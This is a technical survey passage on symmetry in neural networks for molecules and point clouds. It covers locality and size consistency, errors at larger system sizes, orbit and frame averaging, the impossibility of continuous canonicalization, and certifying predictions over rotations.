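Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, describe a network with all five, called MACE. It predicts the total energy as

E = Σᵢ Eᵢ({r_ij, z_j} for j in N(i)),

where N(i) is the set of atoms within a cutoff distance of atom i, r_ij is the arrow from atom i to neighbour j, and z_j is the neighbour's chemical element.

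Two results follow from this formula. If a crystal repeats the same cell m times, every copy of an atom has the same neighbourhood and so the same Eᵢ, which makes the total m times the energy of one cell. And if two groups of atoms, A and B, are further apart than the cutoff, no atom in A has a neighbour in B, so

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B).

*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) calls this second property size consistency, and defines it for subsystems that don't interact.

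Neither result uses rotation symmetry. They would still hold if each Eᵢ gave a different answer for neighbours along the x-axis than for neighbours along the y-axis. But the two kinds of property are worth more together. If A turns by g and B turns by a different rotation h, and they stay far apart, then

E(gA and hB) = E(gA) + E(hB) = E(A) + E(B).

Rotation invariance of the whole system covers only the case in which all parts turn together. Locality extends it to parts that turn independently, such as the grains of a metal, which are small crystals facing different ways. A local network trained with augmentation can learn this approximately, because it is trained on each neighbourhood in many orientations. Augmentation gives a network without locality no examples of parts turning independently, because it rotates each training system as a whole.

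A sum over atoms isn't enough if each term also depends on the whole system. For example, if every term Eᵢ took the system's overall composition as an input, adding a distant block of another material would change all of them.

### From 64 to 512 atoms

At constant density, a box with eight times as many atoms has eight times the volume, so its side doubles. How much the error in the total energy grows depends on whether the errors of individual atoms cancel.

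Let the error in each atom's contribution have an average b, shared by all atoms, and an independent random part of typical size s. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the total for N atoms is then

√(N²b² + Ns²).

The table applies this formula to three cases, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

| Error per atom | Total error, 64 atoms | Total error, 512 atoms | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
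| Shared error of 1 meV | 64 meV | 512 meV | 8 times |
| Independent errors of 1 meV | 8 meV | 22.6 meV | 2.8 times |
| Independent errors of 1 meV plus a shared 0.1 meV | 10.2 meV | 56.0 meV | 5.5 times |

In the last case, the shared error contributes less than the random errors at 64 atoms, so a test on small systems might not reveal it. At 512 atoms, it contributes more than twice as much as the random errors.

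Exact rotation symmetry doesn't stop errors from adding up in larger systems, because an equivariant local model makes the same error on every rotated copy of a neighbourhood. A model trained with rotational augmentation has an additional error that varies with orientation. In a liquid, neighbourhoods point in all directions, so these additional errors partly cancel. In a single crystal, the neighbourhoods of equivalent atoms have the same orientation, so the additional errors are also the same, and their total grows eightfold when the crystal has eight times as many atoms.

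Tests suggest that shared errors are common. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports that in Kellner and Ceriotti's work on liquid water, the difference between the average predicted energy and the reference energy grew roughly in proportion to N.

A learned correction can even introduce an error that grows with the number of atoms, despite adding up local terms in the right way. *What Does a Semilocal Machine-Learning Correction Actually Learn?* (2026) studies corrections to density functionals, the approximate formulas that chemists use to calculate the energy of electrons. A semilocal correction adds up contributions from each point in space, much as MACE adds up contributions from atoms. With two functionals, SCAN and r²SCAN, the original error hardly grew with the size of the molecule (slopes of 0.00 and 0.12), but after correction the slopes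 were 2.54 and 1.71. The correction reduced the growth only for functionals whose error already grew with size, by 63% for B3LYP and 42% for PBE.

### Larger coordinates and diluted attention

A network that takes raw coordinates as input also has to handle values outside its training range when the system is larger. Suppose it was trained on boxes of 64 atoms centred on the origin. In a centred box of 512 atoms at the same density, only the middle eighth of the volume lies within the training range, so about 448 atoms have at least one coordinate outside it. Subtracting the centre doesn't help, because the box itself is bigger. Random shifts during training do help if they are wide enough. A network that takes only the vectors between near neighbours as input avoids the problem, since those vectors have the same range of lengths in both boxes.

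The transformers that Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained stayed approximately invariant outside the range of transformations used in training. Their accuracy on QM9, a collection of small molecules, also largely held up outside that range. Training on more augmented copies from within the range improved results on larger transformations, and invariance to shifts depended especially on the number of copies.

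Attention, the operation by which transformers exchange information between particles, depends on the number of particles as well. The network computes a score s_j for each particle j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

Suppose one neighbour matters and has exp(s) = 63, while every other particle has exp(s) = 1. With 64 particles in the sum, the important neighbour gets a weight of 63/(63 + 63), or 50%. With 512 particles and the same scores, it gets 63/(63 + 511), or 11%. The extra particles dilute the information from that neighbour, even though the network's rule hasn't changed.

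Dilution is less severe if the network learns to give distant atoms very low scores. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) looks for this in a transformer given raw coordinates and no list of neighbours. Its attention fell with distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones, but levelled off beyond about 20 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), probably because the training data contained few pairs of atoms so far apart.

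That decline would be too slow to prevent dilution in a bulk material. The number of atoms at distance r grows as r², so if the weights fall as 1/r², their sum within a radius R, before normalisation, is proportional to R. Doubling the radius would roughly halve the share that goes to near neighbours, and with 1/r it would cut the share to about a quarter. This calculation assumes that the attention pattern stays fixed, but Kreiman and colleagues found some flexibility. In later layers, the distance containing 90% of an atom's attention was larger in sparse surroundings, and some parts of the network attended to neighbours by rank instead of distance.

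### More planets, and planets further away

*Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) tested changes in the number of planets and in position separately. Its networks predict where a star and its planets will be after moving briefly under gravity. They trained on systems with three planets, each randomly rotated and shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20, so the ordinary networks also learned from varied positions and orientations.

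One test added two planets. The other kept three planets but centred the random shifts 200 units from the origin, ten standard deviations away. The results, which the paper reports as plots, were as follows:

| Network | Equivariant to rotations and shifts | Two more planets | Systems shifted by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATr (the paper's own network) | Yes | In the best group | No loss |
| SE(3)-Transformer | Yes | In the best group | No loss |
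| SEGNN | Yes | Behind the best group | No loss |
| Ordinary transformer | No | In the best group | Fails |
| GCA-GNN | No | Errors too large for the plot | Fails |

Equivariance determined the result for shifted systems but not for larger ones. The three networks that performed best with extra planets all use softmax attention, the weighting described above, and one of them is an ordinary transformer. The normalised weights may have helped by keeping the size of each network's internal values stable as planets were added. So normalisation can be useful in a small system even though it can dilute information in a big one.

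The test with extra planets was mild. The number of bodies rose only from four to six, and the new planets orbited within the same distance of the star as the old ones. Each planet had at most a tenth of the mass of the lightest star, so adding two barely changed the orbits of the others. A larger box of atoms is a harder test because it has many more particles and also coordinates outside the training range.

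A later paper from the same line of work, *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal* (2023), used systems of 16 bodies grouped into a varying number of clusters. Two versions of the network that were equivariant to every combination of rotations and shifts needed less training data than a version equivariant only to rotations about the centre of mass. The paper attributes this to the larger symmetry group. One likely reason is that centring the whole system still leaves each cluster in a different place. However, the paper did not test these networks on systems larger than those in training.

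### Tests on larger molecules

Few studies have trained an equivariant model and an augmented one on the same small molecules or materials and then compared them on larger ones. The closest recent example favours a network without built-in rotation symmetry.

*Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (Frank, Ripken and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to generate the 3D shapes that a molecule can take, given its chemical bonds. The training molecules had 44 atoms on average. To test extrapolation to larger sizes, the researchers used 102 molecules with more than 100 atoms each. For every correct shape, they measured the distance to the closest generated shape, averaged over atoms. Their larger non-equivariant transformer had a median distance of 1.51 Å, compared with 1.60 Å for MCF-L, the previous best model, which has 242 million parameters. They report that it beat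 ET-Flow, an equivariant model, by a wider margin.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because ET-Flow differs in other ways too. The transformer also received the number of bonds on the shortest path between each pair of atoms, which indicates which atoms are close together in a molecule of any size. Its errors were still large, with a median distance about four times the 0.39 Å on test molecules from the same collection as the training data, although long flexible molecules would probably have larger distances in any case.

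On molecules of ordinary size, equivariance helped these networks produce more shapes that closely matched the correct ones, but it made training about 3.5 times slower. Frank and colleagues could therefore train the non-equivariant version for longer with the same computation. Making the non-equivariant network bigger also improved its results on the large molecules, from 1.60 to 1.51 Å.

Generalising to larger molecules seems easier when the difference in size is smaller. *Orbital Transformers for Predicting Wavefunctions in Time-Dependent Density Functional Theory* (2026) trained its model, OrbEvo, on molecules of 8 to 20 atoms and tested it on molecules of 23 to 29. The paper concludes that OrbEvo generalises to the larger molecules. It also suggests that these aren't necessarily harder, because small molecules can have stronger or more complicated electron motion.

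### What links the rule at one size to the rule at another

Permutation symmetry leaves an important choice open. Consider a layer that takes n numbers and returns n numbers:

f_n(x)ᵢ = a_n xᵢ + b_n Σⱼ xⱼ.

This layer is permutation-equivariant for any a_n and b_n. Training on inputs of 64 numbers determines a₆₄ and b₆₄ but not a₅₁₂ or b₅₁₂. For 512 numbers, keeping b the same makes the second term a sum, while dividing b by eight makes it an average. Both choices keep the layer equivariant, but they give different outputs.

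In *Any-dimensional equivariant neural networks* (2023), Levin and Díaz found that equivariant networks generalised poorly, even on simple linear functions, when they were extended to larger inputs without any condition relating the sizes. Networks that met such a condition did significantly better.

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, explain what the condition should be. One first has to decide when a small input and a larger one count as equivalent. For example, the set {1, 3} could be equivalent to the same set padded with zeros, or to a set in which every element appears twice:

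| Operation | {1, 3} | Padded: {1, 3, 0, 0} | Duplicated: {1, 1, 3, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rule is compatible if equivalent inputs always give equivalent outputs. Sums are compatible with padding with zeros, and means are compatible with duplication. The maximum is compatible with duplication but not with padding, since an added zero would become the maximum of a set of negative numbers. A system's total energy behaves like a sum, because empty space adds nothing, while its energy per atom behaves like a mean.

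Levin and colleagues also require continuity, which means that similar inputs give similar outputs even when their sizes differ. If a compatible family of functions satisfies

distance between outputs ≤ L × distance between inputs

with the same constant L at every size, then its outputs converge as larger and larger samples approach the same underlying object.

Their experiments trained networks on small sets and tested them on larger ones. Averaging worked best for estimating a statistical property of the points' distribution, while taking the maximum worked best for finding the largest distance from the origin. The networks were permutation-invariant in both cases, so the difference came from how well each operation suited the task. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee accuracy. On a task that involved counting weighted triangles in graphs, a network that provably transfers between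 sizes did badly because it couldn't represent the right function.

In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) ask how much data such transfer requires. They describe the correct rule as a weighted combination of patterns, such as averages over elements or interactions among a few of them, and assume the same weights are correct at every size. They look for a number of training samples that guarantees a given accuracy on all larger systems, whatever the size of the training systems.

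The answer depends on how quickly the contributions of more complicated patterns shrink. If they shrink only as a power of the pattern's complexity, the error falls as a power of log n, where n is now the number of samples. In one case covered by Tahmasebi and Weber's theorem, for sets of single numbers, the error is proportional to 1/(log n)². Cutting that error to a quarter requires squaring the number of samples, for example from a thousand to a million, and cutting it to a quarter again requires a trillion. If the contributions shrink exponentially and fast enough, the error falls nearly as 1/n. Tahmasebi and Weber give local functions on graphs as a natural example of exponential decay, which is another reason to build in locality.

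The assumptions also make the error at every larger size equal to the error at the training size. The extra samples are therefore needed because one sample count must be enough for training systems of any size. They don't include the samples needed to learn effects that appear only in large systems.

### Distant charges and unfamiliar neighbourhoods

Long-range forces are one such effect. Two opposite unit charges in empty space attract each other with an energy of about 1.4 electronvolts at a distance of 10 Å and 0.7 at 20 Å. A local model with a 6 Å cutoff and no atoms in between gives the same energy at both distances. It can be exactly equivariant and size-consistent and still miss the difference entirely. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* notes that size consistency doesn't imply that a model includes all the relevant physics.

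A longer cutoff helps only if the training data contains the longer distances. At about the density of atoms in water, a box of 64 atoms is 8.6 Å wide and a box of 512 is 17 Å. If the box repeats periodically, as is usual in simulations of materials, the longest wavelength that fits is the box's width. Training on the small box therefore provides no examples of charge or density varying over distances longer than 8.6 Å.

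Attention over all atoms removes the fixed cutoff, but the model still needs training examples. Kreiman and colleagues report that their transformer accurately reproduced the interaction energy of two water molecules, including its smooth decline as they separated. An equivariant network trained on the same data was also accurate in this test.

A large system can also contain neighbourhoods that are absent from small ones. A long polymer can fold back and touch itself, and a large crystal can have a missing atom or a boundary between grains. Equivariance extends what a model has learned about one neighbourhood only to rotated copies of it. The neighbourhood of an atom beside a gap isn't a rotated copy of any neighbourhood in a perfect crystal, so a model trained only on perfect crystals has to extrapolate to predict that atom's local term, whatever the orientation.

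Researchers often try to catch such cases by giving each atom an uncertainty score and combining the scores into one for the system. Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, found that the usual ways of combining the scores become less reliable as systems grow. If one atom at a defect scores 10 and the rest score 1, the mean is 1.14 for 64 atoms but only 1.02 for 512, so the defect nearly disappears from the average. The maximum still shows the defect, and it stays roughly constant with size in systems that contain defects. But it rises with size in systems without defects, because more atoms give more chances of a high score. A threshold chosen on 64-atom boxes could therefore flag ordinary 512-atom boxes as unfamiliar.

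## Can a symmetry guarantee be added to an ordinary network?

A wrapper can make a trained network's predictions exactly equivariant without changing its weights. One kind runs the network on transformed copies of each input and combines the outputs. Another moves each input to a standard pose before passing it to the network. A certificate gives a narrower guarantee, proving that the prediction for one input stays the same over a range of transformations.

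### Averaging over the whole group

Orbit averaging replaces a network f with

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ(g)⁻¹ f(gx),

where the sum runs over all |G| members of a finite group. For each g, the program transforms the input, runs the network and undoes the transformation on the output.

To see why the result is exactly equivariant, transform the input by some member h of the group:

f̄(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ_g ρ(g)⁻¹ f(ghx).

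Write k = gh. Then g = kh⁻¹, so ρ(g)⁻¹ = ρ(h)ρ(k)⁻¹. As g runs through the group, k also takes every value in it exactly once, and therefore

f̄(hx) = ρ(h) (1/|G|) Σ_k ρ(k)⁻¹ f(kx) = ρ(h) f̄(x).

The proof doesn't use the weights or the training data, but it does require every member of the group, since otherwise k and g would run through different sets.

For example, suppose a network predicts the force on an atom in a flat molecule, and the true force is (2, 0).

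| Turn applied to the molecule | Network's prediction | Prediction turned back |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2.0, 0.4) | (2.0, 0.4) |
| 90° | (0, 1.8) | (1.8, 0) |
| 180° | (−2.6, −0.2) | (2.6, 0.2) |
| 270° | (−0.2, −2.4) | (2.4, −0.2) |

The average of the last column is (2.2, 0.1). If the molecule starts out turned by 90 degrees, the program runs the same four copies in a different order and turns each prediction back by 90 degrees less than before. The average is then (−0.1, 2.2), which is the earlier average turned by 90 degrees. The predictions for the four poses are now consistent, but they all have the same error.

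Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* that averaging does not change a network that is already equivariant. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that full averaging is an orthogonal projection onto the invariant functions, so the averaged network is the invariant function closest to the original in mean squared distance.

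The drawback of averaging is that the network must be run once for each transformation, which means four times for quarter-turns but 3,628,800 times for the orderings of ten objects. *Frame Averaging for Equivariant Shape Space Learning* (2021) notes that averaging over all rotations, reflections and shifts of 3D space would mean approximating a six-dimensional integral with no limit on the size of the shifts.

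### Is the gap only a matter of averaging at test time?

If orbit averaging makes any network symmetric, the advantage of an equivariant architecture might come entirely from averaging at prediction time. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* reports a result of this kind. Its networks classify points in the plane, whose labels alternate around a circle and repeat every 360/n degrees. The equivariant model runs a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the scores.

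In a repeat run of the experiment, an "augmented" model that was given only one copy at test time did not reach 80% accuracy when n was 4 or more, even with 3,200 training examples. When it also averaged over the n copies at test time, it needed the same number of examples as the equivariant model (1,600 for n = 12). The two models' accuracy curves were bit-for-bit identical in all 245 pairs of runs compared.

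This match is a mathematical identity, as the paper explains, and we can learn little from it about ordinary augmentation. During training, the "augmented" model had already averaged the scores of the n copies before computing the loss, so averaging at test time turns it into the equivariant model.

The same training procedure could explain why the model did so badly on single copies. Suppose a point in the positive class scores 10, −2, −2 and −2 at four rotations. The loss is computed on the average, 1, which gives the correct label even though three of the four copies are misclassified. Ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy, so it would penalise those three errors. Orbit averaging would also make a network trained that way exactly invariant, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be.

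The paper limits its claim to networks that combine the copies only at the output. Cohen and Welling's group convolutions keep equivariant features in every layer, and averaging an ordinary network's outputs doesn't reproduce these features.

The study is inconclusive about how the number of training examples that symmetry saves changes with n. In theory, that number should grow in proportion to n, which corresponds to a slope of 1 on the paper's logarithmic scale. The estimated slope was 1.28, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72. A rerun with more finely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82, with an interval too wide to show whether the number grows or shrinks with n.

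The author is most confident in a result about averaging over the wrong rotations. Some models averaged over n rotated copies spaced at 0.7 times the correct angle. For n = 6, they needed 3,200 training examples, compared with 100 for the correct spacing and 800 for no averaging. The evidence that wrong rotations are worse than correct ones is firm, but the evidence that they are worse than no averaging is weaker.

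### What a random sample of transformations guarantees

For a large group, a program can average over a random sample of transformations. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) work out how large the sample must be if the program uses the same sample for every input.

Once the class of possible functions is rich enough, making every function in it exactly invariant by weighted averaging requires all |G| transformations in the group. For functions of d numbers that should not depend on the numbers' order, polynomials of degree d(d + 1)/2 − 1 are already rich enough.

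Approximate invariance requires far fewer evaluations. Tahmasebi and Weber measure asymmetry by the squared difference between f(x) and f(gx), averaged over inputs and transformations. To reduce it to a fraction ε of its original value, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

n = 2.67 × (ln|G| + ln(1/δ) + 0.7) / ε

transformations. The table applies this formula with δ = 0.01. The typical difference is the square root of the average squared difference.

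| Size of group | ε | Typical difference falls to | Transformations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.1 | 32% | 512 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 0.1 | 32% | 882 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.0001 | 1% | about 512,000 |

Making the group a million times larger adds only 370 transformations. But reducing the typical difference to 1% takes a thousand times as many transformations, or half the members of the smaller group. The advantage over full averaging is therefore large only when the group is huge or a rough symmetry is good enough. For the group of four quarter-turns, full averaging takes fewer evaluations and is exact.

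The formula can be pessimistic. In an experiment in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, a network learned a function of 20 numbers that does not depend on their signs, so the group has 2²⁰ members. Averaging over a random set of 32 sign patterns at test time gave most of the available reduction in loss.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose a network outputs 1 for an object at one of 100 rotations and 0 at the other 99. Averaging over all 100 rotations gives 0.01 at every pose. Averaging over five fixed rotations gives 0.2 at five poses and 0 at the other 95. This reduces the average squared asymmetry by about four-fifths, but an attacker can still choose one of the five poses where the output is 0.2.

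An appendix to the paper covers stronger guarantees. For a sample to work for every input at once, it must grow with the size and dimension of the input space. A sample that works for every function with a bounded rate of change must, in general, have a size proportional to |G|, even for a single input.

The program can instead draw new transformations for each prediction, uniformly from the whole group. An attacker then gains nothing by turning the input, because x and gx produce the same distribution of outputs. The expected output equals the full average, and *Data Augmentation* (2026) adds that random averaging preserves the invariant part of a function exactly, while the rest shrinks as more transformations are sampled. However, two runs on the same input can disagree. With five new rotations per prediction, the network in the example outputs 0 about 95% of the time and 0.2 or more otherwise.

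A program can reduce this variation by choosing transformations to suit the input. The method in *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) learns a distribution of transformations that turns along with the input. In a test with an untrained network, predictions varied less with this distribution than with uniform draws at every sample size.

### Turning a point cloud to its principal axes

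Canonicalization uses only one transformation per input. For a point cloud X, the program finds the transformation h that takes a standard pose to the cloud's actual pose, runs the network on h⁻¹X, and applies ρ(h) to the output. If the cloud turns by g, the program finds gh instead. The network then receives

(gh)⁻¹gX = h⁻¹X,

exactly the input it received before.

For shifts, the standard pose can simply have its centre at the origin. For rotations, Puny and colleagues use the cloud's principal axes. Their program subtracts the centre t from every point xᵢ and computes the covariance matrix

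C = Σᵢ (xᵢ − t)(xᵢ − t)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular axes, and each eigenvalue measures how far the cloud spreads along its axis. Ordering the axes by spread and lining them up with x, y and z gives the cloud a standard orientation, but leaves the direction along each axis undetermined. For example, an aeroplane lined up by its longest axis could have its nose at either end. Three axes with two possible directions each give eight alignments, of which four are rotations and four include a mirror reflection.

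Puny and colleagues keep all the alignments and average over them. They call such a set a frame, F(X), and require it to turn with the input, so that F(gX) = gF(X). The averaged prediction is

(1/|F(X)|) Σ ρ(h) f(h⁻¹X), summed over h in F(X).

When the input is rotated by g, each h becomes gh. The network still receives the same inputs as before, and each output is multiplied by ρ(g), so the average is exactly equivariant. Four evaluations replace an average over infinitely many rotations. This is consistent with Tahmasebi and Weber's result, because a frame uses different transformations for different inputs.

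Puny and colleagues tested frame averaging on computer-designed 3D objects. The networks had to predict the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point. The table gives the error on the largest set, which has 100,000 objects. "Rotated" means randomly rotated in 3D.

| Network | Trained and tested on original poses | Trained on original, tested on rotated | Trained and tested on rotated |
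|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.188 | 0.419 | 0.231 |
| PointNet with Vector Neurons | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| PointNet with frame averaging | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.149 |
| DGCNN | 0.058 | 0.173 | 0.112 |
| DGCNN with Vector Neurons | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| DGCNN with frame averaging | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

Frame averaging beat augmentation by a wide margin on rotated objects for both networks. It also beat Vector Neurons, which are equivariant by design. It did slightly worse than plain DGCNN on objects in their original poses, where an unconstrained network can use orientation as a clue. In predicting the motion of five charged particles, a network with frame averaging had an error of 0.0057, compared with 0.0071 for the best earlier model, and made each prediction faster.

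Frames can also help when they are too large to average over in full. To classify graphs regardless of how their nodes are numbered, Puny and colleagues trained networks with a single random renumbering per pass. A network that drew from all possible renumberings scored 50%, no better than guessing, while one that drew from a frame scored 100%. Because the method only wraps a network, others have applied it to existing designs. *FA-KPConv* (2025), for example, applies it to the point-cloud network KPConv.

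### When two axes have nearly equal spread

The standard pose can change abruptly. For example, a flat molecule might have two oxygen atoms at (1.01, 0) and (−1.01, 0) and two carbon atoms at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The spread along each axis is the sum of the atoms' squared distances from the centre along that axis.

| Distance of each oxygen from the centre | Spread along the oxygen axis | Spread along the carbon axis | Longest axis |
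|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.040 | 2.000 | Oxygen |
| 0.99 | 1.960 | 2.000 | Carbon |

Moving the oxygen atoms inward by 0.02 turns the standard pose by 90 degrees. The carbons in the network's input are now where the oxygens were, so the network may give a very different energy. Averaging over the frame doesn't help, because the frame contains only half-turns and reflections of the current pose.

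The wrapped network is still exactly invariant to rotation on both sides of the jump, but it is no longer continuous, and similar inputs can give very different outputs. An ordinary network is continuous, so the wrapper can make predictions less stable while adding symmetry.

When the spreads are exactly equal, the longest axis isn't defined. Puny and colleagues note that such clouds are rare among all possible clouds, and that the frame varies continuously elsewhere, though it can change a lot near them. But symmetric objects have equal spreads. A round table has no longest axis in the plane of its top, and methane has none in any direction.

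A better choice of standard pose can't solve the problem in general. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, begin with a simpler group, the shifts of a number by whole units. A canonicalization y(x) must differ from x by an integer and must give the same result for x and x + 1. If y is continuous, then y(x) − x is continuous and always an integer, so it is constant. Then y(1) equals y(0) + 1, but it should equal y(0). So y must jump somewhere, as the fractional part of x does when x reaches a whole number.

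Dym and colleagues use algebraic topology to show that rotations also have no continuous canonicalization for n points in d dimensions when n ≥ d ≥ 2, which covers any 3D cloud of three or more points. The result also applies to methods in which a network learns the standard pose, such as the one by Kaba and colleagues. Those methods turn learned vectors into perpendicular axes, which fails when the vectors are parallel or close to zero, and training can't remove every such failure. Even where the pose jumps, the final prediction doesn't jump if the network happens to give the same output for both poses.

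Larger frames don't fix this either. Dym and colleagues prove that for rotations in two dimensions, no finite frame with equal weights preserves continuity for every network. For reordering n points in two or more dimensions, an equally weighted frame preserves it only if it includes all n! orderings.

Their solution is to give the members of the frame unequal weights that depend on the input. In two dimensions, for example, a program could take each point in turn, rotate the cloud until that point lies on the positive x-axis, and weight the result by the point's distance from the centre. A point's direction is undefined at the centre, but its weight falls to zero as it approaches, so the weighted average stays continuous.

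This example takes n evaluations for n points. Dym and colleagues show that n(n − 1) are enough in three dimensions. For a cloud of 100 points, that is 9,900 evaluations, compared with four for the principal-axis frame. Continuity can therefore require far more evaluations than symmetry alone.

### Proving a prediction over a range of angles

A certificate covers one input under every transformation in a chosen range, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' grid search tests only the poses on its grid.

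Bound propagation can prove that a network's label won't change over a range of rotation angles. It works out the lowest and highest value that each input can take over that range, then passes those limits through every layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

Suppose a point starts at (1, 0) and turns by up to 30 degrees, and a classifier labels it positive if x + y − 0.9 is above zero. Over this range, x = cos θ lies between 0.866 and 1, and y = sin θ lies between 0 and 0.5. Adding the lower limits gives

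0.866 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.034,

so the certificate fails. Yet the classifier is right at every angle, and its lowest true score is 0.1. The calculation combined the smallest x, which occurs at 30 degrees, with the smallest y, which occurs at 0.

Splitting the range solves this:

| Range of angles | Lowest x | Lowest y | Lower limit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 0.866 | 0 | −0.034 |
| 0° to 15° | 0.966 | 0 | 0.066 |
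| 15° to 30° | 0.866 | 0.259 | 0.225 |

Both halves are now above zero, which proves that the label holds over the full range. A certificate can therefore fail even when no bad pose exists, because the limits are too loose to rule one out.

The intervals tend to get looser with each layer, so a deep network may need many small ranges. Dividing an angle and two shifts into 20 parts each makes 8,000 boxes, and the program has to propagate intervals through the network for each one.

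### Proof by counting votes

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. It replaces the classifier's single prediction with a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of the input, much like Engstrom and colleagues' defence, and then calculates how far an attacker must rotate the input to change the majority vote.

Suppose the program turns a point cloud about the vertical axis by random angles between −15 and 15 degrees, and the network labels a share p of all these copies "chair". If an attacker first turns the cloud by α degrees, the copies cover a window that overlaps the old one except for α of its 30 degrees. Even if all the lost copies had voted "chair" and all the new ones vote against it, the share of votes for "chair" is at least

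p − α/30.

So "chair" keeps its majority for every turn smaller than 30 × (p − ½) degrees. If p is 0.9, that is 12 degrees.

The program can't try every angle, so it has to estimate p from a sample, and the proof holds only with high probability. If 90% of the sampled copies vote "chair", a standard limit on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) gives these certificates at 99.9% confidence:

| Copies sampled | Lower limit on p | Certified turn in either direction |
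|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 6.4° |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 10.2° |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 11.4° |

Widening the window to the full circle removes the limit. Rotating the cloud then leaves the set of copies unchanged, so the certificate covers every angle whenever p is above one half. This is orbit averaging by vote, and it works only if the network recognises the object at more than half of all angles.

The argument assumes that rotating by α and then by θ is the same as rotating once by α + θ. That holds for coordinates but not for photographs, which lose detail with each rotation. A valid certificate for photographs must also account for the resulting changes in pixel values, which shrinks the certified range or lengthens the calculation.

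### Combining smoothing with exact invariance

A laser scan of a chair can differ from an earlier scan in two ways at once: the chair has turned, and measurement errors have moved its points slightly. Smoothing can handle the measurement errors by adding random Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate. If the network gives the same label to a share p of the noisy copies, no displacement δ shorter than

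r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 5 cm and p = 0.9, r is 6.4 cm. This is the total over all coordinates, so it allows one point to move by 6.4 cm or 1,000 points to move by 2 mm each. A quarter-turn of a chair moves most of its points much further.

If the network f is exactly invariant, the certificate covers rotations too. For any rotation R,

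f(Rx + η) = f(R(x + R⁻¹η)) = f(x + R⁻¹η).

If Gaussian noise η has equal variance in every direction, R⁻¹η has the same distribution as η for any rotation R, so p is the same in every orientation. A single certificate therefore covers Rx + δ for every R and every δ shorter than r. With an ordinary network, the program would have to certify each orientation separately.

The invariance can come from the architecture or from a wrapper. Smoothing also fixes the main weakness of the principal-axis wrapper, whose output can jump when two axes have nearly equal spread and a small movement of the atoms swaps their order. Smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Near the jump, some copies fall on each side, so the share of votes changes gradually as the atoms move.

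The table compares the methods for a network that isn't equivariant by construction.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Network evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full orbit averaging | Exact equivariance | All, for a finite group | One per member of the group |
| Averaging over a fixed random sample | Small average asymmetry, with high probability | On average only | Proportional to ln\|G\|/ε |
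| Canonicalization | Exact equivariance, but with possible jumps | All with a well-defined standard pose | 1, plus finding the pose |
| Principal-axis frame | Exact equivariance, but with possible jumps | 3D clouds with three different spreads | 4, or 8 with reflections |
| Weighted frame | Exact invariance without jumps | All point clouds | Up to n(n − 1) for n points in 3D |
| Bound propagation | Same label over the tested range | Each input that passes the test | One interval calculation per box, often thousands |
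| Randomised smoothing | Same majority label over a calculated range, with high confidence | Each input with a clear majority | Hundreds to thousands |

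## When is guaranteed symmetry the requirement that matters?

A symmetry guarantee takes extra computation, whether it comes from special layers, averaging or a certificate. It is worth having when a rare or tiny asymmetry can do damage that an average over test cases doesn't show. Four conditions make this likely:

- Someone or something searches over poses. An attacker does this on purpose. A program that looks for a crystal's lowest-energy shape can do it by accident, because it moves towards whatever the model scores best, errors included.
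- Errors accumulate. A simulation feeds each prediction into the next step, so a small error that keeps pointing the same way can grow.
- Symmetry requires some quantity to be exactly zero. A small error is then the whole answer.
- The choice of axes is arbitrary. Two laboratories that store the same crystal in different orientations should get the same result.

### What random tests can rule out

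Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests in random poses. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

Failing on 0.1% of poses is a good result when poses are random, but a poor one when a search can try many of them. A search over 1,000 independent poses finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

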